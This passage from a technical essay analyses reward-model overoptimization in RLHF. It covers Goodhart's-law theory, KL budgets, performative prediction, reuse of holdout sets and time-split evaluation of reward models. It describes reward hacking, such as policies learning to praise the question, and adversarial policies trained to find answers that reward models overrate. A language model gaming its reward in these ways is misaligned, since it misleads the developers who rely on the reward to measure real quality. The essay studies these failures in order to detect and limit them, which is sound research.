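*The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (Majka and El-Mhamdi, 2025) drops the assumption that the error is independent of the truth. If the truth has variance a, the error has variance b and their covariance is c, the share of a large score gain that is real becomes (a + c) / (a + b + 2c). With a = 1 and b = 0.5, the share is 62% if the reward model tends to overrate good answers (c = 0.3) and 78% if it tends to underrate them (c = −0.3). A negative share means that optimization does harm from the start, which is possible only if the error varies more than the truth does. Whether the share is positive or negative,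 the truth doesn't rise and then fall as the score increases, because the relation between them is linear.

Majka and El-Mhamdi also prove that the correlation between score and truth among the selected answers shrinks towards zero as selection gets stricter. In the example with independent noise, the correlation is 0.82 over all answers but about 0.3 among those that score more than 5 points above average. A reward model can therefore get much worse at ranking the highest-scoring answers while optimization against it still improves them.

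### What makes the true value fall

Very large errors can make the average true value fall if they are common enough, because most extreme scores then come from extreme errors, as in Gui and colleagues' analysis of best-of-n sampling. A distribution is heavy-tailed if the probability of exceeding x shrinks more slowly than any exponential function of x. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) shows that when errors are heavy-tailed and independent of a true value with a much lighter tail, the average true value of answers above a score threshold returns to the starting policy's average as the threshold rises.

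This wipes out the gain but leaves the policy no worse than when it started. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) distinguishes this weak effect, in which further optimization is useless, from a strong one, in which it does harm. Majka and El-Mhamdi construct a strong case by making the error heavy-tailed and usually largest on the worst answers. Optimization then drives the true value to its minimum.

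With heavy-tailed errors, a KL penalty offers little protection. Suppose the error exceeds t points with probability 1/t³, so the reward model overrates one answer in a billion by more than 1,000 points. If a policy writes such answers 0.5% of the time and otherwise behaves as before, its KL divergence from the original policy is only about 0.07 nats, but its average score rises by more than 5 points. With answers overrated by a million points, the same increase takes only about 0.0001 nats. With normally distributed errors, getting the same increase from larger errors takes more KL divergence, because large errors become rare so quickly.

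Kwa and colleagues looked for heavy tails in two public reward models, with 1.4 billion and 7 billion parameters. The larger model's scores for 16,000 texts written by a language model were roughly normally distributed, as were the smaller model's scores for random strings of tokens. The larger model's scores for random strings were ambiguous. They also searched for text that the larger model would overrate. Writing the best text they found just 1% of the time would take 13 nats of KL divergence and raise the average score by less than 0.03 points. A more powerful search might find worse errors, but these results are evidence for light tails.

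Kwa and colleagues also prove that light-tailed errors can't produce overoptimization if they are independent of the answer's true value. They therefore suspect that the fall Gao and colleagues observed came from errors that depend on that value.

They give an example in which the errors average zero at every level of quality. True value has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The score is exact for answers more than one point from the mean, but all other answers get a random error with a standard deviation of 2. Working through this example gives the following averages:

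| Answers kept | Share of all answers | Average true value |
|---|---|---|
| Score above 1 | 37% | 0.74 |
| Score above 2 | 14% | 0.57 |
| Score above 4 | 2% | 0.32 |

Excellent answers are rare, so among high scorers they are outnumbered by ordinary answers with lucky scoring errors. As the threshold rises, the average falls to about 0.32 and then climbs towards 1, because the better ordinary answers need less luck to reach a high score. It doesn't return to 0.74 until fewer than one answer in a trillion passes, so in practice the fall is permanent. Kwa and colleagues state that the average eventually falls to zero, but this appears to be a mistake.

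Bukharin and colleagues' attacks on reward models fit this explanation better than they fit the heavy-tail one. Their attacker only had to find bad answers that scored above the average, and it did so on most prompts.

### How much improvement the comparisons can support

Aouad and colleagues ask how much true improvement a given number of comparisons can support, however well developers use them. In their model, each possible answer has its own gold reward, drawn independently from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. Each answer is relevant to a given prompt with probability p. Developers have M comparisons, which they chose without knowing the rewards, and the policy may move at most K nats. With natural logarithms, the expected gain is at most

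σ√(2 · min{K, log(1 + 2pM)}).

The limit from K applies even to a policy with perfect knowledge of the gold rewards. It follows in four steps:

1. Let G be the chosen answer's gold reward minus the mean. The starting policy chooses without regard to reward, so under that policy G is normal with standard deviation σ, and the average of e^(tG) is e^(t²σ²/2) for any positive t.
2. By a standard inequality in information theory, the new policy's average of any quantity f is at most K plus the logarithm of the starting policy's average of e^f. Setting f = tG gives t × gain ≤ K + t²σ²/2.
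3. Dividing by t gives gain ≤ K/t + tσ²/2.
4. This is true for every positive t, and the right-hand side is smallest at t = √(2K)/σ. The two terms are then equal, and they add up to σ√(2K).

A policy that moves 2 nats can therefore gain at most 2σ, and it has to move 8 nats to gain 4σ.

The limit from M comes from counting answers. M comparisons involve at most 2M different answers, and on average at most 2pM of these are relevant to a given prompt. The comparisons provide no information about any other answer, so its expected reward is the mean. A policy can do no better than pick the best of about 2pM random draws, which on average beats the mean by at most σ√(2 log(1 + 2pM)).

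Aouad and colleagues also show that developers can come close to this limit by comparing every pair among about √(2M) answers. When K and M are large, the gain is within a factor of roughly √2 of the maximum, even with random labelling errors.

In the formula, gold reward levels off, but in experiments it often falls. The scorer in the proof gives each answer its expected gold reward given the comparisons, and optimizing against such a scorer can't reduce the expected gold reward. Real reward models also give high scores to answers unlike any in their training data, without lowering those scores to account for the lack of evidence.

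Aouad and colleagues tested whether the highest gold reward grew with √(log M) in their experiment with a 70-billion-parameter gold model, described earlier. The formula explained most of the variation in peak gold reward, with an R² of 0.970 to 0.992 for exact labels and 0.947 to 0.963 for noisy labels.

The data clearly rule out growth as fast as √M or M, but not log M. For the smallest reward model with exact labels, R² was 0.992 for √(log M), 0.990 for log M, 0.803 for √M and 0.571 for M. With noisy labels, log M fit slightly better than √(log M). Each fit had two adjustable constants and used only ten reward models, which is too few to separate two such similar curves.

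The gold rewards were not normally distributed for any of the four prompts that Aouad and colleagues examined, so the formula seems to tolerate some departure from normality. They increased M by adding prompts, with 300 comparisons for each, so their results don't separate the effect of more comparisons from the effect of more varied prompts. They also fitted only the height of the peak, not the KL divergence at which it occurred.

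If the law is right, the useful KL budget is about log(2pM), so doubling it requires roughly squaring the number of comparisons. When 2pM is 1,000, the budget is 6.9 nats. Doubling that to 13.8 nats requires a 2pM of one million, which takes a thousand times as much data and raises the maximum gain by only 41%. Collecting ten times as many comparisons adds 2.3 nats, whatever the starting point.

These budgets can't be used directly as stopping points for reinforcement learning. Under the law, the budget for 1,000 comparisons is at most 7.6 useful nats, but in the first round of Wolf and colleagues' iterated RLHF experiments, which used 1,000 comparisons, the gold reward didn't drop below zero until about 200 nats. Much of the KL in reinforcement learning comes from changes that don't affect the reward. The law is probably a better guide to how slowly the budget grows than to its size.

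*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) reaches a harsher conclusion from a similar model. It proves that a sufficiently capable agent causes a catastrophe by maximizing an imperfect reward, unless that reward contains an astronomical amount of information about the true one. But if optimization is weak, a reward with even a little of that information can improve on the status quo.

### Why fresh comparisons may escape the logarithm

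The law assumes that developers choose which answers to compare before learning anything about the rewards. Iterated RLHF violates this assumption, because each round's answers come from a policy that earlier labels have shaped. Aouad and colleagues leave that case to future work, so the following calculation is an inference from their result.

If every batch of comparisons supported its own KL budget, splitting the data into batches would raise the total. A single batch with 2pM at 10,000 supports 9.2 nats. Ten batches with 2pM at 1,000 would support 6.9 nats each, or 69 in all. This assumes that each new policy's answers vary in quality as much as the original policy's did. Wolf and colleagues' policies lost variety when they continued from one round to the next, so the true gain from splitting is probably smaller.

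Gao and colleagues made a similar prediction from their formula for reinforcement learning. If the policy covers a total distance d (the square root of KL) in k equal rounds, each with a fresh reward model, the final gold reward is higher by β × d × log k than with one reward model throughout. With the invented coefficients used earlier, four rounds would raise the gold reward at the original peak distance from 1.79 to about 4.3. The prediction assumes that each new reward model is as good for its round as the first one was, and that distances add up across rounds. It is also optimistic if the policies lose variety between rounds.

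In *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning*, Kim, Yun and colleagues (2026) prove a more precise result for a version of DPO that labels the current policy's answers in each round. Let ε be the remaining error and C the number of comparisons needed to learn anything useful about the target policy from the starting policy's answers. A method limited to the starting policy's answers needs about C/ε² comparisons, while one that labels fresh answers each round needs about C × log(1/ε). Reducing the error tenfold takes 100 times as many comparisons with the first method, but only two or three more batches of about C comparisons with the second. Each update brings the policy closer to the target, so the next batch contains more of the answers the target policy would give.

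The advantage begins only after a first batch of about C comparisons, and in the worst case C grows exponentially with the distance between the starting policy and the target. *General Exploratory Bonus for Optimistic Exploration in RLHF* (2025) cites a related result that the number of samples can grow exponentially as the KL penalty weakens if developers simply sample from the current policy. Fresh labels may therefore let developers refine a policy with far fewer comparisons, but reaching distant answers may still take a great many.

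Kim and colleagues also assume that the policy class contains the ideal policy and that labels follow the true preferences, apart from random noise. Neither assumption is realistic for human judgements of a language model's answers. If the people labelling share a bias, fresh labels would bring the policy closer to their biased preferences.

### Retraining against a population that reacts

Retraining on fresh data can also change the data that the model must score next, because the people or policies being scored may react to each new version. In *Performative Prediction*, Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020) study models that influence the data they are later used on. For example, loan applicants may alter their finances to suit a bank's scoring rule. The bank retrains on the altered data, applicants react to the new rule, and the cycle repeats. The researchers ask whether this cycle reaches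 a stable model, one that retraining leaves unchanged.

Perdomo and colleagues prove that it does if three conditions hold:

- **Smoothness:** a small change in the model or the data changes the slope of the training loss by at most β times as much.
- **Strong convexity:** the loss is bowl-shaped, with a curvature of at least γ everywhere.
- **Weak reaction:** changing the model's parameters by one unit shifts the data by at most ε units, where ε is less than γ/β.

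(This β is unrelated to the one in the overoptimization formulas.) Each retraining then multiplies the distance to the stable model by at most εβ/γ. After ten rounds, at most about 0.1% of the distance remains if that factor is 0.5, but up to 35% may remain if it is 0.9. If any of the three conditions fails, retraining may never settle. The survey *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) repeats that warning.

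A stable detector is the best one for the malware that its own deployment provokes, but it can still be inaccurate if that malware is hard to catch. Perdomo and colleagues show that, with a further condition on the loss, a stable model is close to the best achievable one when attackers react weakly.

Malware authors probably don't satisfy these conditions. The theorem assumes that deploying the same detector twice leads to the same malware, but authors learn new techniques, and software changes even when nobody is reacting to a detector. Authors also respond to verdicts, which can flip after a slight change to the detector. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026) notes that such flips are common when people act on whether a prediction crosses a threshold, and that there may then be no stable model.

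Perdomo and colleagues give a simple case in which the right answer is 1 whenever the model predicts less than 0.5, and 0 otherwise. With repeated retraining, the model's prediction alternates between 0 and 1 forever. Something similar could happen if malware authors switched back to an old technique whenever a detector trained only on recent files had stopped recognizing it. Keeping old examples would help break that cycle, but the theorem covers only retraining on the latest data. A large population of malware authors might also react more smoothly than any one of them, since they wouldn't all switch at once.

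Developers have more control over how strongly a policy reacts to a change in the reward model. A stronger KL penalty makes the ideal policy react less, so a strong enough penalty could satisfy the condition on ε, but it would also limit what the policy learns. Wolf and colleagues point out that reinforcement learning generally violates this kind of condition in practice.

The theorem may also explain why restarting from the original policy worked best in their experiments. With a restart, the same reward model should produce roughly the same policy every time, as the theorem requires. If training continues from the previous round's policy, the result also depends on every earlier reward model. This explanation is an inference, and the loss of variety that Wolf and colleagues blame could explain the difference on its own.

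The other conditions are also hard to meet. A neural network's loss isn't strongly convex in the network's parameters. *Performative Prediction with Neural Networks* (2023) relaxes that requirement but assumes a different limit on the strength of the reaction. With finite data, the number of samples that Perdomo and colleagues' proof requires per round grows exponentially with the number of features, so the guarantee has no practical value for Android apps, which have millions of possible features.

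### How long a fixed test lasts

A fixed test set can become unreliable with reuse, even if nobody trains on it. In *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015) showed this with pure noise. They generated 10,000 training examples and 10,000 test examples, each with 10,000 random features and a random label, so no classifier's true accuracy could exceed 50%. They kept the features that correlated with the label in the same direction in both sets, then combined the 500 with the strongest training correlations into a classifier. It scored over 63% on the test set because they had used that set to choose the features.

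Their remedy is an algorithm called Thresholdout, which controls what developers learn about the test set. It compares a model's training score with its test score. If the two are close, it reports only the training score, which reveals almost nothing about the test set. If they differ by more than a slightly randomized threshold, it reports the test score with added noise and deducts one from a budget. It stops reporting scores once the budget runs out. In the experiment with random labels, Thresholdout kept the reported accuracy within about four points of the true accuracy.

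Developers can ask a vast number of questions in this way as long as few of them reveal overfitting. Suppose they want 1,000 answers accurate to within two percentage points, with 95% confidence. To allow for 100 cases of overfitting, they need about 25 times as much test data as if they had fixed all the questions in advance, before counting the proof's large constants.

Dwork and colleagues also give a simpler bound. If developers have learned k bits from the test so far, the chance that the next result is misleading is at most 2^k times what it would be on a fresh test. On a fresh test of 10,000 examples, the chance that a single model's measured accuracy is off by three points or more is at most about 3 in 100 million. After 20 pass-or-fail results, the bound is still only about 3%, but after 25 it exceeds 100% and so provides no guarantee.

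This is a worst-case limit, and a test may remain useful for much longer if developers don't act on every result. But training uses every score to update the policy, and a run that scores half a million answers against a fixed reward model is far beyond what the bound covers. The bound is more relevant to a separate test set that developers consult only occasionally.

Even then, it protects only against overfitting to the particular examples in the test. Dwork and colleagues assume that those examples come from the same distribution as the cases developers care about. If the test contains only answers from an early policy, it can give the wrong result for a later policy even if it has never been used.

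## Applying time-split evaluation to reward models

Malware researchers addressed a similar problem with time-split replay, which can be adapted fairly naturally to reward models. Checkpoints, the copies of the policy that developers save at intervals during training, can take the place of months. Most of the method carries over, but the test data would depend on which reward model was being tested, whereas a malware replay relies on data that is the same for any detector.

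### Three constraints on the comparisons

The three constraints that Kan and colleagues set for a fair replay translate as follows:

| Malware detector | Reward model |
|---|---|
| Every training app predates every test app | Every training comparison comes from an earlier checkpoint than every test pair |
| Harmless and malicious test apps date from the same period | Both answers in a test pair come from the same checkpoint |
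| The test set contains a realistic share of malware | Good and flawed answers appear in the proportions that the policy now produces |

Testing a reward model only on comparisons collected after its training data stops it from getting credit for tricks that the data already covered. Suppose a policy learns, halfway through a run, to open every answer by praising the question. If developers pool comparisons from the whole run and split them at random, some of these answers end up in the training set, labelled as worse. A reward model trained on that set then ranks the rest correctly in the test, although the one used during the run had no such examples and rewarded the praise. In iterated RLHF, the training set can include every round so far, as long as the test pairs come from a later one.

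Pairing answers from the same checkpoint stops a reward model from passing the test by recognizing which checkpoint wrote an answer. If later checkpoints usually write better answers, a reward model that simply prefers their style will look accurate on pairs that mix checkpoints. But training depends on the reward model correctly ranking answers from the current policy.

Mismatched pairs of correct and wrong answers can make a test almost useless for predicting overoptimization. *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation Through the Lens of Reward Overoptimization* (Kim, Kang and colleagues, 2025) compared how well 16 versions of a mathematics test predicted overoptimization in 14 public reward models. One version followed RewardBench, a widely used benchmark, in which people wrote the correct solutions and a version of GPT-4 without RLHF wrote the wrong ones. Its scores explained only 3% of the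 variation in overoptimization for one of the two policies tested. This rose to 18% when GPT-4o rewrote the correct solutions, 25% when the wrong ones came from a variety of models, and 82% with both changes. The human solutions were about half as long as the rewritten ones, so length alone may have revealed which answer was correct.

The test in *It Takes Two* (Lu, Shen et al., 2024) is harder to interpret for a similar reason. The researchers paired answers from two policies of different quality on 1,000 prompts. Their best reward model did well on an ordinary benchmark, but its preferences differed from people's on about 40% of these pairs. Each pair had one answer from each policy, so the result doesn't show how well the reward model ranked answers from the same policy. Some of the disagreement is also unavoidable, since people often disagree with one another.

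The rule about the mix matters because some pairs are easier than others. Suppose, with invented figures, that a reward model ranks a good answer above a flawed one 90% of the time but gets only 60% of other pairs right. If half of all answers are flawed, half of random pairs are mixed, with one good answer and one flawed one, and accuracy is 75%. If only 5% of answers are flawed, fewer than a tenth of pairs are mixed, and accuracy is 63%. A balanced test would therefore overstate the reward model's accuracy on a policy that rarely makes mistakes. Kan and colleagues advise malware researchers to reassess the share of malware regularly, but a policy's mix can change within a single run. The simplest way to keep the mix right is to draw both answers at random from the checkpoint.

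The choice of test prompts also matters. In *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024) rewrote a growing share of their test prompts and found that accuracy became steadily worse at predicting how well policies performed after reinforcement learning.

### A curve and its area

To plot a decay curve, an evaluator needs a replacement for calendar time, and the square root of the KL divergence is a reasonable one. Gao and colleagues found that, without a KL penalty, KL grew roughly with the square of the number of training steps, so equal steps of √KL correspond to roughly equal amounts of training. If four checkpoints were instead spaced evenly in KL up to 64 nats, only one would fall in the first half of such a run.

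Here is an example with invented accuracies, for a reward model trained only on answers from the starting policy:

| √KL | KL in nats | Accuracy on that checkpoint's pairs (invented) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 0.74 |
| 4 | 16 | 0.72 |
| 6 | 36 | 0.66 |
| 8 | 64 | 0.58 |

The area is calculated the same way as AUT. Averaging each pair of neighbouring accuracies gives 0.73, 0.69 and 0.62, and the mean of these is 0.68. Guessing would score 0.50, so by the last checkpoint the reward model has lost two-thirds of its initial advantage over it.

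A pooled random split would hide this decline. The training half would contain answers from all four checkpoints, and the test might give a single accuracy of, say, 0.73. Even if the training data stayed separate, pooling the test pairs would give an accuracy of 0.675 if each checkpoint supplied the same number of pairs, or 0.71 if 70% came from the first checkpoint. A developer could not tell from either figure that the reward model is now close to guessing.

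Accuracy can also fall without any decay in the reward model, because the policy's answers have become more alike and so harder to rank. In the earlier example, accuracy fell from 0.75 to 0.63 with no change in the reward model's skill on either kind of pair. The comparison that Chow, Kan and colleagues used for Android malware can separate these effects. An evaluator would train a second reward model on the original data plus half of a checkpoint's comparisons, then test both models on the other half. The gap in accuracy shows how much fresh labels would recover, while errors that both models make probably reflect harder pairs or the limits of the model.

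### Why each reward model needs its own run

Researchers can test different malware detectors on the same archive, but no such archive exists for reward models, because a policy's later answers depend on the reward model that trained it.

Suppose reward model A overrates long answers and reward model B overrates confident ones. A policy trained against A writes longer and longer answers. If an evaluator tests B on saved checkpoints of that policy, B will appear robust because the policy wasn't trained to exploit B's weakness. A policy trained against B would have become overconfident, and B would have rated its answers too highly. Checkpoints from another reward model's run therefore tend to understate decay. They also make the comparison unfair, since only A is tested on answers optimized against its own errors. The bias could be large, because the attacks that Bukharin and colleagues found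 rarely worked on a second reward model.

The evaluator therefore has to repeat the training run for each reward model. Frick, Li and colleagues (2025), in *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF*, call a full run the gold standard but consider it prohibitively expensive, so they use cheaper tasks to predict its result.

Best-of-n sampling is a partial exception. Because the policy stays the same, any number of reward models can reuse one large archive of answers, with each model selecting the answers it scores highest. Kim and colleagues used up to 1,024 answers to each of 500 problems, so each reward model still had to perform more than 500,000 evaluations. But selection at that scale reaches only 5.9 nats, so the archive covers only mild optimization.

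### Errors among the highest-scored answers

Average accuracy also gives too little weight to the errors that matter most. Suppose 1% of a policy's answers are bad but contain a trick that makes the reward model score them above all others. Only about 2% of random pairs include such an answer, so the trick can lower average accuracy by at most two points. But in best-of-100 sampling, at least one such answer would appear 63% of the time, and the reward model would choose it. Reinforcement learning would make the trick more common, and average accuracy would fall noticeably only after the trick had spread.

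Wen and colleagues ranked answers by gold reward and built test sets from different parts of the ranking to see which pairs best predict a policy's outcome. For best-of-n sampling, the most informative pairs contained a middling answer and a poor one. For reinforcement learning, they contained a very good answer and a middling one, probably because stronger optimization moves the policy further up the ranking.

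These pairs show whether a reward model recognizes excellent answers, but not whether it overrates terrible ones. To find overrated answers, an evaluator has to sort a checkpoint's answers by reward model score and have a trusted judge compare the top few percent with typical ones. If the top answers no longer win most of these comparisons, further optimization is likely to do harm. Majka and El-Mhamdi showed that ranking accuracy within the top group can fall while optimization still helps, so it is a poorer guide.

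### What studies of evaluation have found

Wen and colleagues also measured how well benchmark accuracy predicts the outcome of training. They trained ten reward models on data with different shares of the labels reversed, then used each in turn as the gold model for the other nine. They scored each reward model by how much optimizing against it raised the gold reward, as a fraction of the gain from optimizing the gold model directly. The rank correlation between RewardBench accuracy and this score was 0.75 for best-of-n sampling and 0.61 for reinforcement learning. Reward models with similar accuracy sometimes produced very different policies. The models differed only in random labelling errors, so accuracy may predict even less about public reward models, which can have quite different biases.

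One result from Wen and colleagues seems to count against testing on the policy's own answers. When every test answer came from the model they later trained, the correlation for reinforcement learning was 0.65, compared with 0.53 to 0.60 for answers from three other models and 0.61 for the original benchmark. For best-of-n sampling, however, it was 0.64, the lowest of the five test sets. They conclude that using the policy's own answers may be unnecessary. But these answers came from the model before training, so the experiment doesn't test whether answers from later checkpoints would be more informative.

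Razin, Wang and colleagues found a larger effect in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*. They trained five reward models on different mixtures of the starting policy's answers and answers from UltraFeedback, a public dataset. A gold model labelled all the answers. Reward variance measures how widely a reward model's scores spread over the policy's answers to the same prompt, after all the models' scores are put on a common scale.

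| Training prompts that used the policy's own answers | Accuracy on the policy's answers | Accuracy on the public answers | Reward variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.660 | 0.630 | 0.630 |
| 75% | 0.656 | 0.732 | 0.616 |
| 50% | 0.640 | 0.758 | 0.555 |
| 25% | 0.616 | 0.754 | 0.438 |
| 0% | 0.587 | 0.762 | 0.314 |

The last model would have ranked first on a benchmark of public answers, but it was the worst at ranking the answers it would have to score in training. Razin and colleagues report that reward models of this kind were poor at training the policy and tended to cause reward hacking.

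They also prove that low reward variance limits how fast a policy can learn. The minimum time to reach a given improvement grows with the inverse cube root of the variance, so cutting the variance to an eighth doubles that minimum. In the experiment, variance correlated at 0.83 with the gain in gold reward after one pass through the prompts, and an average of variance and accuracy correlated at 0.94. Accuracy alone correlated negatively, but much of that was probably due to a sixth reward model, which ranked every pair correctly and gave nearly equal scores. Among the other five, variance and accuracy on the policy's answers rose together, so we can't tell which mattered more.

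Variance depends on the policy as well as the reward model. When Razin and colleagues trained several policies against four public reward models, the best reward model differed from one policy to another. An evaluator should therefore measure variance at each checkpoint alongside accuracy.

Newer benchmarks fix some of these problems. *RewardBench 2* (2025) reports that reward models score about 20 points lower on it than on the original RewardBench, and that its scores correlate highly with results from both best-of-n sampling and reinforcement learning. According to the survey *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026), the benchmark uses new human prompts and asks the reward model to pick the best of four answers. Guessing therefore scores 25% rather than 50%, which may account for part of the drop. New prompts reduce the risk that a reward model has trained on the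 test, but the answers are still fixed, so they don't change as the policy changes.

Kim and colleagues scored reward models directly by their degree of overoptimization, γ. They optimized with best-of-n sampling and fitted one curve to the reward model's score and another to the true reward, both plotted against √KL. Then

γ = (area between the two curves) / (area under the true-reward curve).

If the reward model's curve always lies above the true one and the areas under them are 3 and 2, γ is 0.5. A perfect reward model would have a γ of zero. γ is similar to the area proposed above, but it measures the policy's progress rather than the reward model's accuracy. Among the 14 reward models, γ explained more than 70% of the variation in reinforcement learning results, even though Kim and colleagues calculated it from best-of-n sampling alone.

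They warn against making γ a target. Their lower-compute tests predicted the results of reinforcement learning better as they tracked γ more closely, but only up to a point. One test explained about 90% of the variation in γ but 74% of the variation in those results, while another that tracked γ less closely explained more than 83% of the variation in the results. γ also treats underrating progress as no better than overrating it, although only overrating misleads a developer into continuing too long. And since γ covers less than 6 nats, it can't show what happens later in a long run.

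### Accuracy by checkpoint

Ackermann and colleagues published a curve of this kind in *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, but only for the toy problem described earlier. They tracked how often a very small reward model agreed with the true reward on pairs of actions drawn from the current policy. The reward model had trained only on the starting policy's actions, so the test satisfies all three constraints. Accuracy started high and fell quickly as the policy moved, and the true reward improved and then got worse. Refitting the reward model with importance weights restored its accuracy near the current policy. For language models, Ackermann and colleagues report gold scores and win rates instead.

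Several results for language models come close to a time-split evaluation. The reward models in *CharacterFlywheel* did little better than guessing on later batches, which suggests how low accuracy might fall in practice, although those batches are not evenly spaced checkpoints from a single run. In *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, Wolf and colleagues compared score distributions every 300 steps on 2,000 unseen instructions, but two distributions can match even if the models rank individual answers differently.

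*Calibrated Decision Rewards* (2026) describes a reward that seems not to have decayed over 100 training steps. A language model judged whether a small policy's answers were correct, and the experimenters checked the rewards against an answer key for all 25,600 answers. The average reward stayed 0.04 to 0.06 below the policy's true accuracy throughout. This is encouraging, but 100 steps is a short run, and the result concerns calibration rather than ranking. A judge that gave every answer a score equal to the policy's average accuracy would be perfectly calibrated but useless for training. Wen and colleagues found almost no relation between calibration error and how well the trained policies performed.

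The same experiment shows that a checkpoint may yield few useful pairs. The policy wrote eight answers to each problem, and for 57% of problems all eight were right or all eight were wrong. With only right-or-wrong labels, an evaluator would have no pairs to rank for those problems.

It can be hard to tell when a reward failed, even when ground truth is available throughout the run. *What Broke & Why* (2026) describes a model trained to search for information and answer questions, with a hand-built reward that gave separate points for searching, citing sources and following a format. By step 1,000, the reward was about 0.50, while the share of held-out questions answered correctly had fallen from 26.8% to 19.9%. Yet the paper dates the final separation of reward and accuracy to step 1,302. Evaluators should therefore define failure before the run begins.

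### What an evaluator can measure now

Bukharin and colleagues think the only reliable measure of a reward model's robustness known so far is how long a policy can train against it before reward hacking appears. An evaluator can measure this by training an ordinary policy against the reward model, saving checkpoints at equal intervals of √KL, and having a gold model score their answers. The result is the number of steps, or nats of KL, to the peak in gold reward. It applies only to that starting policy, learning algorithm and penalty. A fair comparison between reward models has to keep these fixed and repeat each run with several random seeds.

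The gold reward changes slowly near its peak, so the peak's exact position is uncertain. The point where half the gain has disappeared should be easier to locate, but under Gao and colleagues' formula, reaching it takes a run more than twice as long as reaching the peak does.

A gold model is also only a substitute for people. *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) reports a more realistic check, in which GPT-4o compared answers from different checkpoints and the researchers converted the win rates into Elo ratings, as in chess. People could make the same comparisons for a handful of checkpoints around the suspected peak.

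The second measurement uses a policy trained to find errors, as in Adv-RM. Because its objective favours bad answers, its gold reward may peak at or near step zero. The number of steps, or nats, before the policy succeeds on half of the prompts is more informative. Success could be defined strictly, as Bukharin and colleagues do, by requiring that the reward model score the answer above average while the gold model places it among the worst few percent of ordinary answers. The evaluator should also report the attacker's training budget, since McFadden and colleagues found many more weaknesses in hardened malware detectors when they increased their attacker's budget.

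The ordinary run estimates how long the reward model will last if the policy finds its errors only incidentally, and the attack shows how soon a deliberate search can find them. If a reward model lasts thousands of steps in the ordinary run but only a few dozen under attack, a stronger optimizer might exploit its errors much sooner than the ordinary run suggests.

Developers can watch for this during training. The survey *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025) recommends tracking disagreement between scorers and examining answers that get a very high reward but do poorly on independent checks. Disagreement is informative mainly in extreme cases. When Bukharin and colleagues compared two reward models, the size of their disagreement correlated with the gold reward at only −0.05 for ordinary answers, but at −0.70 for answers from the attacking policy.
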